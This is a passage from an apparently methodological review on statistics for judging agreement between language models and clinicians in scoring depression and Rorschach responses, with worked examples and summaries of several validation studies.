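With two raters, the person variance is the covariance of their scores, which is 10 here. The residual variance is half the variance of the differences between their scores, which is 0 because every difference is 3. The offset variance is half the squared offset minus the residual variance divided by the number of people. The first term is 4.5 and the second is 0, so the offset variance is 4.5. The consistency ICC leaves the offset variance out of the denominator, giving 10/10, or 1.00. The absolute-agreement ICC includes it, giving 10/14.5, or 0.69.

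The consistency ICC is enough for a study that only ranks people, for example, to see whether more depressed people sleep worse. Absolute agreement matters when someone will apply a threshold to the scores, or when a model takes over from a clinician halfway through a trial.

*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both the consistency and absolute-agreement ICCs, along with a one-way ICC that ignores which rater gave which score. If the three values are nearly equal, there is no systematic difference between the raters. If the consistency ICC is higher than the absolute-agreement ICC, there is an offset, and the one-way ICC is misleading. In the example, the one-way ICC is 0.63, the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.69 and the consistency ICC is 1.00, so the offset is clear from the three coefficients alone.

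Papers often report "the ICC" without naming the version. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, note that experts don't agree on the right formula even for the simpler case of repeating a questionnaire. The labels for ICC values vary too. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* follows a guideline by Koo and Li that counts an ICC between 0.5 and 0.75 as moderate. Pimentel and Meyer (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment*, use Cicchetti's bands, in which 0.60 to 0.74 is good. An ICC of 0.69 can therefore be called moderate or good, so the value, its version and its confidence interval are more useful than the label.

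The ICC also depends on how much the people being rated differ. If the clinician's totals had been 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 and the model had again added three points, the absolute-agreement ICC would be 0.90 instead of 0.69. The MAE would still be 3, which is a good reason to report it alongside any ICC.

### Yes/no items and screening decisions

At the usual screening threshold of 10, the clinician flags one of the five people and the model flags two. They disagree only about the person with totals of 8 and 11, so percent agreement, the share of cases in which they give the same answer, is 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

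kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept their own rate of yes answers but assigned them at random. The clinician's answer is yes for 20% of people and the model's for 40%, so by chance both answers would be yes 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the time and no 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, for a total of 56%. With observed agreement of 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.55.

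The two measures differ most for rare symptoms. In the following table, a clinician and a model decide whether each of 100 people has a symptom that the clinician finds in only five.

| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician: yes | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Clinician: no | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The raters agree on 93 people out of 100, but they would be expected to agree on 91.4% by chance, so kappa is only 0.19. The model missed four of the five people with the symptom. If half the people had the symptom and the raters still disagreed on seven, percent agreement would again be 93%, but kappa would be 0.86.

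Pimentel and Meyer point out that when 5% of cases are positive, a program that always answers "absent" is right 95% of the time but has a kappa of 0. For rare symptoms, they recommend reporting kappa together with sensitivity and positive predictive value, the share of the model's yes answers that the human rater confirms. In the table, sensitivity is 20% and positive predictive value is 25%. These two figures are more informative to a clinic than kappa because they separate missed cases from false alarms.

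When the criterion is a yes or no but the model gives a graded score, researchers often use the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = (pairs in which the positive case scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (all positive–negative pairs)

Among the five transcripts, the one person the clinician flags has a higher model score than the other four, so the AUC is 4/4, or 1.00. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing models before anyone has chosen one, but it can't show that the model's threshold is in the wrong place. A paper that reports only the AUC leaves out how many people the model would wrongly flag at a threshold of 10.

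### Ordinal items

Most depression items have ordered answers, such as 0 to 3. Plain kappa treats a 0 against a 3 as no worse than a 2 against a 3. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

Quadratic weights penalize a disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-step difference counts four times as much as a one-step difference. For example, a clinician's five PHQ-8 totals fall in the severity bands none, none, mild, mild and moderate, and the model's fall in mild, mild, mild, moderate and moderate. Unweighted kappa is 0.12 because only two of the five pairs match. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.48 because every mismatch is only one band wide. Linear weights, which count a two-step difference twice as much as a one-step difference, give 0.29. A paper should therefore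 state which weights it used.

Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, but it allows any number of raters and missing ratings:

alpha = 1 − (average disagreement within a text / average disagreement between any two ratings in the data)

Alpha depends on how the researcher measures disagreement, which for totals is usually by the squared difference. In the example, the squared difference is 9 between scores for the same person and averages about 22.8 across all pairs of the ten scores, so alpha is 0.60. If totals are treated as unordered categories, as the expert totals in the crisis-chat study may have been, alpha falls to 0 because no two of the ten scores are identical.

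Weighted kappa suits two raters who both scored every text on an ordinal item. Krippendorff's alpha suits larger or changing groups of raters, provided the study states which measure of disagreement it used.

### Two models with the same average error

A second model scores the same five people 5, 1, 9, 5 and 13. It is also off by three points each time, but alternately too high and too low. The table compares it with the first model, which is always three points too high.

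| Measure | Suits | Always +3 | Alternately +3 and −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Totals | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Offset | Totals | +3.0 | +0.6 |
| Pearson correlation | Ranking by totals | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Consistency ICC | Ranking by totals | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | Totals | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | Totals, several raters | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Weighted kappa on severity bands, quadratic | Ordinal items | 0.48 | 0.80 |
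| Percent agreement at 10 | Yes/no items, with kappa | 80% | 100% |
| Kappa at 10 | Yes/no items | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| AUC | Graded score, yes/no criterion | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two models have the same MAE and the same absolute-agreement ICC, but they make different kinds of errors. Subtracting three points from every score would make the first model match the clinician exactly, while no simple correction would fix the second. The second model still classifies everyone correctly at the threshold of 10 because none of its errors happened to move anyone across it, but a sample of five is too small to show that this was luck.

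For total scores, the offset, the MAE and both ICCs together would have shown the difference. Researchers should also report the kappa at the threshold if the scores will be used for screening.

### Comparing the model with a second human

An agreement of 0.65 between a model and a clinician is poor if two clinicians reach 0.90 but good if they reach 0.60. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) includes a collection of texts in which three people rated the intensity of loneliness on a five-point scale, with an alpha of 0.90. Replacing one person's ratings with those of the best of eleven models lowered alpha to 0.61. If the model's scores were distributed much like the human ones, this implies an alpha of about 0.47 between the model and a human. Without the human alpha for comparison, that figure might look acceptable for a subjective quality like loneliness.

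The model's agreement with clinicians and the clinicians' agreement with each other should be calculated on the same texts, because some texts are easier to rate than others. Both should also use the same kind of comparison. If each clinician's ratings have a reliability of 0.60, two clinicians correlate at about 0.60, but one clinician correlates at about 0.70 with the average of three others, because averaging removes some noise. A study that compares the model with an average of three clinicians, but clinicians only in pairs, would therefore make a model that is as good as a clinician look better. To avoid this, a study can leave out each clinician in turn and compare both that clinician and the model with the average of the rest.

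The human figure also limits what the model can be expected to reach, as the section on choosing human ratings explained.

### Confidence intervals and sample size

A bootstrap gives confidence intervals for any of these measures. The researcher draws as many people as the sample contains, at random and with replacement, and calculates model–human and human–human agreement for them. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each measure form its interval. It is best to also calculate the difference between the two agreements in every repetition, because the same difficult texts affect both. The interval for the difference shows whether the model does worse than a second human.

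The draw has to select people rather than individual answers, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. A study with 84 people who each give 26 answers has an effective sample size much closer to 84 than to 2,184.

The table shows approximate 95% intervals around an observed correlation of 0.80, calculated with Fisher's transformation. Intervals for an ICC between two raters are similar.

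| People rated | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| 200 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.76 to 0.83 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many people. With 20 people, an agreement of 0.80 is consistent with either a mediocre or an excellent rater. Running the model again on the same 20 transcripts doesn't narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from which people were sampled.

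Rare symptoms need far larger samples because few people in a sample have them. In the table of 100 people above, the usual approximate formula gives an interval for kappa of about −0.4 to 0.8, which is too wide to be useful. With 1,000 people and the same proportions, the interval would be about 0 to 0.37. Researchers who can't find that many can deliberately include more people with the symptom, but percent agreement, kappa and positive predictive value from such a sample don't apply to an ordinary clinic.

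### The alternative annotator test

The coefficients above don't show whether agreement is high enough to let a model do the rating. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test for this. It checks whether the model represents the other annotators (their term for raters) at least about as well as a left-out human does. It requires at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 texts.

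Suppose three clinicians give the fourth person in the example totals of 8, 7 and 10, and the model gives 11. The test leaves out one clinician at a time and uses the root-mean-square difference to measure how far that clinician and the model each are from the other two clinicians.

| Left-out clinician | Distance from the other two | Model's distance from the same two | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
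| Gave 8 | 1.6 | 2.9 | Clinician |
| Gave 7 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Tie |
| Gave 10 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Clinician |

For yes/no items, the share of the other raters who gave the same answer replaces the distance. After going through all the texts, the researcher calculates two shares for each clinician. One, written ρᶠ, is the share of texts on which the model was at least as close as the clinician. The other, ρʰ, is the share on which the clinician was at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats the clinician if a one-sided paired *t*-test supports

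ρᶠ > ρʰ − ε

where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the human raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Testing against several clinicians gives the model several chances to win by luck, so the procedure applies a correction for this (the Benjamini–Yekutieli method). The model passes if it beats at least half of the clinicians.

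Because of the allowance ε, a model can pass the test even when the clinician is closer more often. Suppose the clinician is at least as close on 60% of the texts and the model on 50%, with ties on 10%. If ε is 0.2, the model fails with 100 texts (*p* is about 0.15) but passes with 400 texts and the same percentages (*p* is about 0.02). Passing therefore means that the model is not much worse than a human rater, and the researcher decides how much worse is tolerable. Calderon and colleagues accept any value of ε that the researcher can justify, including by the consequences of mistakes. For suicide risk, it would be hard to justify an ε of 0.2 because clinicians are expensive.

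For comparing models, they recommend averaging ρᶠ over all the human raters, which gives the chance that the model does as well as or better than a randomly chosen rater. They prove that a model can reach the maximum of 1 on numerical ratings by always giving the average of the human ratings, because no other number has a smaller total squared distance from those ratings. The test therefore can't detect a bias that all the raters share. If all the clinicians overrate talkative patients, a model that gives their average rating will overrate them too and still score 1.

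Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten collections of ratings. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. In one collection, which comes close to psychological rating, experts had judged replies to messages from queer teenagers on ten qualities. Every model did well on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other qualities, several of which required more emotional understanding or context. Passing on one item therefore doesn't show that a model will pass on another, and researchers should test each symptom separately.

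When most texts have the same rating, a model can pass the test without reading them. In one collection of text summaries, experts had given 89% the top score of 5 for consistency with the source, so a model that always answered 5 would tie with a left-out expert on most summaries and pass. The same problem arises with symptoms that most people don't have, where most ratings are 0. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each text by the inverse of how common its majority rating is, so that the few texts with a rare rating together count as much as the many with a common one. Anyone who applies the test to a rare symptom should use these weights and also report sensitivity.

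When a clinic has only one expert, as many do, the researcher can recruit less experienced raters, such as trainees, and test whether their ratings or the model's are closer to the expert's. The result depends on the trainees, because a model easily outperforms careless ones. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to describe the human raters and report how well they agree with each other.

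### When different clinicians rate different patients

The alternative annotator test compares the model with identified individuals, each of whom must have rated a reasonable number of the texts. In a large clinic, each patient may have ratings from a different set of three clinicians. Omar and colleagues, who include all three researchers who developed the earlier test, designed a version for this situation that doesn't require knowing who gave which rating.

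It repeatedly draws a sample of texts with replacement and three human ratings for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the human ratings, replaces one rating per text with the model's, and calculates alpha again. The model passes if, in at least about 95% of the draws,

alpha with the model + 0.1 × (1 − alpha of humans only) > alpha of humans only

The added term is how much alpha may fall when one clinician is replaced. The limit is 0.02 when the clinicians reach an alpha of 0.80 and 0.04 when they reach 0.60, so the test is stricter when the clinicians agree more.

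In simulations with 200 texts and known correct answers, the method accepted 98% of the models that were more accurate than the human raters and fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones. With 100 texts, it accepted 88% of the more accurate models. It also made better decisions than the alternative annotator test on the same simulated data, probably because it pools all the ratings instead of splitting them by rater.

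Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 collections of ratings. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations when prompted to reason step by step, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. The collection mattered more than the model, as all the models passed on restaurant reviews and none did on loneliness.

They recommend the test only when the human raters' alpha is at least 0.2, because below 0.1 a model that answers at random can pass. A model can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of raters. In a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot replies, four models passed when all the ratings were pooled, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups tested separately. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx raters.

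### Tuning on one set of texts, validating on another

Any agreement statistic will be too high if researchers calculate it on the texts they used to improve the prompt. Pimentel and Meyer describe a protocol that prevents this and apply it to the Rorschach, a test in which people say what they see in ten inkblots. Trained assessors code each response, for example as morbid content if the person describes something as damaged ("a butterfly with a broken wing") or sad.

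The first stage is for development, and anything can change during it. Pimentel and Meyer took 60 responses from the test's reference sample, half of them morbid according to the assessors. A balanced set makes it easier to see whether a model misses cases. They tried nine models and dropped three, mainly for not following the required output format. GPT-4.1 agreed best with the assessors, with a kappa of 0.72, but they chose the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini because it cost 80% less and agreed almost as well.

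The researchers then read the disagreements and revised the prompt. With early versions, the model coded any mention of fire as morbid, so they added a rule that the person must describe a damaged object. Other new rules covered blood, skeletons and masks. They froze the prompt when most of the remaining disagreements were over cases on which people might also differ.

With 60 responses, a kappa of 0.72 has a confidence interval from about 0.54 to 0.90, so the ranking of the better models is uncertain. This matters little because the second stage tests the chosen model again.

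That stage used different people, 84 patients of a hospital assessment service in Chicago. Their test records (protocols) contained 2,176 responses, of which a natural share, about 9%, were morbid. Pimentel and Meyer ran the frozen prompt on all the responses three times and deliberately did not study the errors, so that the data stayed usable for later tests.

| | Result in the three runs |
|---|---|
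| Percent agreement with the assessor, per response | about 95% |
| Kappa with the assessor, per response | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Sensitivity | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.69 to 0.73 |
| ICC with the assessor, total per person | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| ICC between the model's own runs, total per person | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Average total per person | 2.63 to 2.71 (assessor: 2.40) |

A program that never coded anything as morbid would have agreed with the assessor on about 91% of the responses, so the model's 95% agreement is less impressive than it looks. Kappa is a better measure of the model's skill. Pimentel and Meyer cite earlier research in which experienced assessors reached a kappa of 0.90 and students 0.81. The model's kappa for single responses was lower than both, but its totals agreed with the assessor's about as well as assessors' totals usually agree with each other.

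These human figures come from protocols other than the 84 in the study, so it is unknown whether two assessors would have reached 0.90 on the Chicago responses. A second human coding of even a third of those responses would have made the comparison much firmer.

Pimentel and Meyer also checked validity against the MMPI-2, a long personality questionnaire. The model's totals correlated with its five scales of depression, anxiety and similar feelings at 0.59 to 0.71, and the assessor's at 0.54 to 0.65, so the model's totals tracked these scales about as closely as the assessor's did. Both sets of correlations are unusually high, however. The 84 patients came from a group that an earlier study had selected because they approached the two tests in a similar way, and in unselected patients Rorschach scores and questionnaires correlate at only about 0.08.

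Content filters are a practical problem to plan for. In Pimentel and Meyer's study, the provider's filter at first blocked several dozen responses, and about five per run remained unscored after they had it turned off. Filters react to violence and sex, so they may remove the responses that a code for damage and distress is meant to find.

### Why agreement rises when responses add up

The kappa for single responses was about 0.73 and the ICC for totals was about 0.95, although both were calculated from the same codes. The ICC is higher partly because errors within one person's protocol can cancel out, as with the MADRS items earlier. If one morbid response is missed and another response is wrongly coded as morbid, the total stays the same.

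Real differences between people also grow faster than random errors as responses are added to the total. With four times as many responses, the gap between someone who often gives morbid responses and someone who rarely does becomes about four times as large, while random errors in the total only double.

The published figures are enough to estimate the ICC for total scores. The model and the assessor disagreed on about 5% of responses, or 1.3 per person. If those disagreements fell at random in both directions, the variance of the difference between the two totals would be about 1.3, with half of that, 0.65, coming from each rater. The totals had a variance of about 9, so the ICC should be around 1 − 0.65/9, or 0.93. The observed values were 0.94 to 0.95.

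The ICC is also high because the people differed a lot: most had few morbid responses and a handful had many.

Based on the published rates, the model missed roughly 40 morbid responses and wrongly scored roughly 60 others as morbid. These errors partly cancel, leaving its scores about a quarter of a point too high per person on average, which is harmless on this scale.

Raters can also disagree about individual responses when the ICC for totals is high. About three in ten of the responses that the model coded as morbid were not coded as morbid by the assessor. Pimentel and Meyer suggest that an assessor check every response the model codes as morbid, reading two to four responses per person instead of 20 to 30. A clinic that acts on a single answer, such as the PHQ-9 item on thoughts of death or self-harm, needs to know the agreement for that item, because an error in one answer can't be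 offset by errors in others, as it can in a total.

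## What validation studies have found

Validation studies compare a model's scores with a criterion, and the meaning of a good result depends on that criterion. Agreement with a clinician who rated the same text shows that the model rates the text much as a trained person would. Agreement with a questionnaire shows that the model can recover how people describe themselves. If the model's scores predict later symptoms, it may have detected an early sign of them, as long as the person's current symptoms don't already explain the match. A correlation of 0.7 would be mediocre between a model and a clinician who both worked from a structured interview, but it is about what experts achieve when they estimate someone's questionnaire score from an essay.

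### The average of earlier studies

Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, reviewed 123 publications on programs that detect depression in what people say or write. Across 43 studies, the programs correctly classified 80% of cases as depressed or not. These figures come from the preprint, and *npj Digital Medicine* published the review in 2026.

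The 80% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answers "not depressed" would also be right about most people in many samples. Balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.50, averaged 0.71 in the 16 studies that allowed the calculation. Fisher and colleagues also took only the best model from each study, which pushes the averages up. Results differed between studies far more than chance would explain, so 80% is a poor guide to what a new study will find.

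Accuracy averaged 84% for structured clinical interviews, 75% for answers to open-ended questions and 70% for conversations with therapists, although only two studies used therapist conversations. Interviewers ask about symptoms directly, so their transcripts contain more evidence. Some of the interview studies may also have based the diagnosis on the same interview, which would inflate accuracy, as described earlier. Fisher and colleagues excluded studies of social media partly to avoid this problem, since researchers often label a post as depressed by reading the post itself. *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) likewise included only studies with standard measures of depression.

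More than half of the 129 results that Fisher and colleagues collected came from the DAIC interviews with the animated interviewer Ellie. DAIC dominates the field but not the review's averages, which use one result per dataset. Most of the programs were older kinds of classifiers trained on labelled examples. The main search ended in March 2024, so the review contains little about prompted models, and nearly all the studies below are newer.

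### Trial interviews: a fine-tuned model against prompted ones

Fodor and colleagues ran the largest of these newer interview studies, using 1,602 MADRS interviews from depression drug trials. They work for Clario, a clinical-trial company that funded the study and has begun to turn the system into a product. They trained their models on 1,100 of the interviews, used 251 to decide when to stop training, and measured accuracy on the remaining 251. No patient was in more than one group.

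Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on examples with known scores. The best fine-tuned model was RoBERTa, which is far smaller than the models behind chatbots and doesn't write text. For each symptom, it reads the matching part of the interview and estimates the probability that the score is above 0, above 1, and so on up to above 5. The model's score is the number of these six probabilities that reach 0.5. For example, if a patient's sleep score is probably above 0, 1, 2 and 3 but probably not above 4, the model gives a 4.

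GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B scored the same test interviews without training, using the LLAMADRS prompt described earlier. The reviewers' scores were the criterion throughout.

| Model | Method | MAE of the total (0–60) | Rank correlation of the total | Item scores within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | 2.96 | 0.867 | 90% |
| MentalBERT | Fine-tuned | 3.29 | 0.842 | 88% |
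| ClinicalBERT | Fine-tuned | 4.32 | 0.754 | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 4.04 | 0.849 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prompted | 4.08 | 0.848 | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompted | 4.13 | 0.851 | 81% |

RoBERTa's totals were about one point closer to the reviewers' totals than the prompted models' were. The methods ranked the patients almost equally well. With 251 interviews, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval from about 0.81 to 0.88, so the gap between the correlations of 0.867 and 0.849 could easily be chance.

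GPT-4.1 ranked patients better than the fine-tuned RoBERTa on eight of the ten items, but RoBERTa had the smaller average error on all ten. For reduced sleep, GPT-4.1 had a rank correlation of 0.79 and an average error of 0.83 points, compared with 0.62 and 0.78 points for RoBERTa. RoBERTa had learned from 1,100 interviews which scores the reviewers tend to give, while GPT-4.1 ranked patients' sleep well but was less accurate at predicting the reviewers' exact scores. A simple correction fitted to some rated interviews, like the regression that Lee and colleagues used, might remove much of the prompted models' extra error. Fodor and colleagues didn't try this, so their comparison favours fine-tuning somewhat.

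Fine-tuned models don't always score better than prompted ones. ClinicalBERT, which was trained on clinical notes, did worse than all three prompted models, and two other fine-tuned models had a larger average error on the total score than all three. Training one shared model for all ten items gave an error of 2.96 points, against 3.49 for ten separate models. Fodor and colleagues suggest that a shared model learns patterns that apply to every symptom, such as that a plain "no" means a low score. They also appear to have chosen RoBERTa using the same test results they report for it, so its lead may be slightly overstated.

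Fine-tuning outperformed prompting most on suicidal thoughts, the item on which a mistake matters most. The fine-tuned RoBERTa's rank correlation with the reviewers was 0.81 and its average error was 0.32 points, compared with 0.59 and 0.91 points for the prompted GPT-4.1. Fodor and colleagues suspect that safety training makes general-purpose models more cautious about this topic. That is possible, but models from three companies gave almost identical results, so the prompt they shared could also be the cause. Even the fine-tuned models that did badly on other items reached a correlation of at least 0.81 on this one, probably because the reviewers scored it in a consistent way that is easy to learn from examples but hard to guess from the written scale.

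The clinic raters and the reviewers agreed almost perfectly, with an ICC of 0.98 for the total score. The reviewers listened to the clinic rater's own interview, including that rater's choice of follow-up questions, so this figure is higher than two separate interviews would give. An earlier study of the same interview guide found an ICC of 0.93, which is a fairer human benchmark. The models fall short of both figures.

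### Detecting faulty human ratings

Fodor and colleagues also wanted to use the scores to find interviews that a clinic rater had scored badly. A second program, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), compared the rater's ten item scores with reference scores and classified the rating as acceptable or not. They measured its performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every classification is right and about 0 for guessing, even if one category is rare.

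The program detected problematic ratings with a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.70 when the reviewers' scores were the reference, 0.12 with RoBERTa's scores and about 0.05 with GPT-4.1's. The test half of the data contained 305 interviews on average, 30 of which had problematic ratings. With the reviewers' scores, the program found 24 of the 30 and raised 12 false alarms. With RoBERTa's scores, it found eight and raised about 36 false alarms, so roughly one warning in five was right, compared with one in ten if interviews were picked at random.

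The figure of 0.70 is less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers defined a problematic rating by how far the clinic rater's scores were from their own. A program given both sets of scores mostly has to learn that rule. The figure for RoBERTa, which is close to zero, shows what the system could do without a reviewer.

This result is compatible with the correlation of 0.867 because the tasks differ in difficulty. Patients in the trials ranged widely in severity, so a model can rank them well even with an average error of three points. Clinic raters and reviewers usually differed by much less than that, so the model's errors hide most of the differences. Fodor and colleagues tried ignoring any disagreement within the model's usual error, but this made detection worse. A trial could more plausibly use such a model to estimate severity than to check its trained raters.

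### A small German model

Weber, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*, fine-tuned a German model on a much smaller collection of 65 MADRS interviews with 44 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Zurich, all with current or past suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Because some scores were rare, they added 61 invented interviews, written by hand or with ChatGPT-4o. The model predicted nine of the ten MADRS items, leaving out apparent sadness because a transcript can't show it.

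The fine-tuned model was off by 0.83 points per item on average, from 0.7 for inner tension to 1.0 for emotional numbness. Weber and colleagues report 75% less error than the same model had before fine-tuning, but that model answered 0 to everything. The fine-tuned model's error was about half that of a better baseline, a program that always predicted an item's average score and was off by 1.70 points.

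A score counted as correct if it was within one point of the clinicians' score. By that measure, 79% to 88% of scores were correct, depending on the item, while 35% to 49% matched exactly. Allowing one point either way is reasonable for the MADRS, since raters often differ by that much, but it is generous on a seven-point scale. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 6, a program that always gives a 3 is within one point 43% of the time.

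Two choices make the results look better than they would be for new patients. The test groups included invented interviews, and severity is probably plainer in a text written to match a score of 5 than in a real patient's interview. Parts of one patient's interviews could also end up in both the training and the test group. Weber and colleagues argue that the repeat interviews took place weeks apart and focused on symptoms, which limits this second problem but doesn't remove it. Fodor and colleagues avoided both problems.

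Two clinicians scored each interview independently and settled larger disagreements by discussion. The team didn't consistently keep the scores from before the discussion, so nobody can compare the model's error of 0.83 with the difference between the two clinicians. The model has only 110 million weights and the team trained it on two consumer graphics cards, so a hospital could run something similar without sending interviews to a company.

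### ChatGPT and ten simulated patients

In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three senior psychiatric nurses wrote ten patient scripts, each with an intended score on a 21-item version of the Hamilton scale. One nurse played the patient while another interviewed and scored the patient without seeing the intended score. ChatGPT-4o then scored each Chinese transcript in three separate chats, and the researchers averaged the results.

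ChatGPT's totals had an ICC of 0.974 with the intended scores, and the nurses' totals had an ICC of 0.992. The scripted patients' totals ranged from 2 to 27 points, with a standard deviation of about 9, and this wide spread makes a high ICC easy to reach. By a rough calculation from the published figures, errors of the same size would give ChatGPT an ICC of about 0.87 among patients whose totals had a standard deviation of 4.

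The nurses and ChatGPT differed more on individual items than on the total score. The nurses matched the scripts perfectly on 11 of the 21 items, and ChatGPT did so on two. ChatGPT gave every patient a 0 for weight loss, although the scripts varied on that item and the nurses scored it perfectly. As in the Rorschach study, errors in the parts were not apparent from the total.

Some mistakes were mechanical. On five occasions ChatGPT gave a 3 on an item with a maximum of 2. It also added up its item scores wrongly in 10 of the 30 runs. Newer models make fewer such errors, and a simple program outside the model can prevent the rest.

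The nurses' near-perfect scores probably set the benchmark too high. The nurses belonged to the small group that had written the scripts, and they saw and heard the patients, while ChatGPT had only a transcript. Because the study used only ten simulated patients, it is useful mainly for showing that a model can get the total score about right while getting individual symptoms wrong.

### Clinical notes

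In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model could estimate CGI-S scores from psychiatrists' routine notes. Clinics rarely record these scores, so estimating them from notes would give researchers an outcome measure for thousands of past patients.

Three psychiatrists on the research team first scored 70 notes from a hospital system in Baltimore and discussed those on which they differed by two points or more. Each then independently scored another 77 notes. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored the same 77 notes using the same depression-specific rubric. When the researchers tested the prompt on the first 70 notes, GPT-4o had struggled with sentences such as "depressed for several weeks but now improving", so they told it to prioritize the patient's current state.

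| Comparison | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Between two psychiatrists | 0.77 to 0.78 |
| GPT-4o and one psychiatrist | about 0.70 to 0.83 |
| GPT-4o and the psychiatrists' average | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 and one psychiatrist | 0.50 to 0.68 |
| Llama 4 and the psychiatrists' average | 0.70 |

GPT-4o's agreement with the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings (0.85) was about as high as another psychiatrist's would have been. If each psychiatrist's scores have a reliability of about 0.775, their average has a reliability of about 0.91 by the Spearman-Brown formula, because averaging reduces noise. A fourth psychiatrist of the same quality would then be expected to agree with the average at about √(0.775 × 0.91), or 0.84, so the 0.85 doesn't show that GPT-4o outperformed the psychiatrists. Llama 4 did clearly worse. Adding six worked examples to the prompt didn't improve GPT-4o's score (0.84),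 probably because the rubric already contained enough information.

GPT-4o matched the average rating for 46 of the 77 notes, rated 22 too high and nine too low, and was off by two points or more on only one. The notes it rated too high tended to mention anxiety, come from inpatients, or contain one or two striking findings from the psychiatrist's examination. The notes it rated too low described a normal examination and mentioned symptoms only in passing, with phrases such as "low at times".

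Agreement was much lower on short notes. Kappa was 0.72 for notes under the median of 1,007 words and 0.92 for longer ones. Length was the only one of six note and patient characteristics tested that showed a significant difference in agreement, and the p-value (*p* = 0.003) is low enough that this probably isn't a chance result of testing several characteristics. About 81% of the typical note was copied from earlier notes, but the share of copied text made no clear difference to agreement.

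This study measures whether GPT-4o reads a note as psychiatrists do. The three psychiatrists hadn't met the patients, so if a note omitted how ill a patient looked, they and the model would agree on a score that was too low. Checking whether the scores are right about the patients would require ratings that the treating psychiatrists made on the day, which Li, Zirikly and colleagues didn't have.

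### Essays about depression

*Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's agreement with both experts and self-report on the same texts, so the two can be compared directly. The study used 955 of the paragraphs that Gu and colleagues had collected by asking people whether they had been depressed in the last two weeks. About a quarter of the people recruited reported a diagnosis of depression and another quarter a diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder, so severe symptoms were more common than in the general population.

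A November 2023 version of GPT-4 filled in the PHQ-9 on each writer's behalf. It first scored the symptoms that the essay mentioned, quoting the relevant words, and then used those scores to estimate scores for the other symptoms. Two psychology experts did the same for 209 essays. The table gives correlations for these essays, including those for GPT-5, which received the same prompt.

| PHQ-9 item | GPT-4 and experts | GPT-4 and self-report | GPT-5 and self-report | Experts and self-report |
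|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Depressed mood | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Sleep | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Worthlessness or guilt | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (0.83). The experts estimated people's own totals no better than GPT-4 did, with both reaching about 0.7. The essays probably limit accuracy, because people don't write down everything they would report on a questionnaire. A better model can't recover information the essays don't contain, and GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4 on every item.

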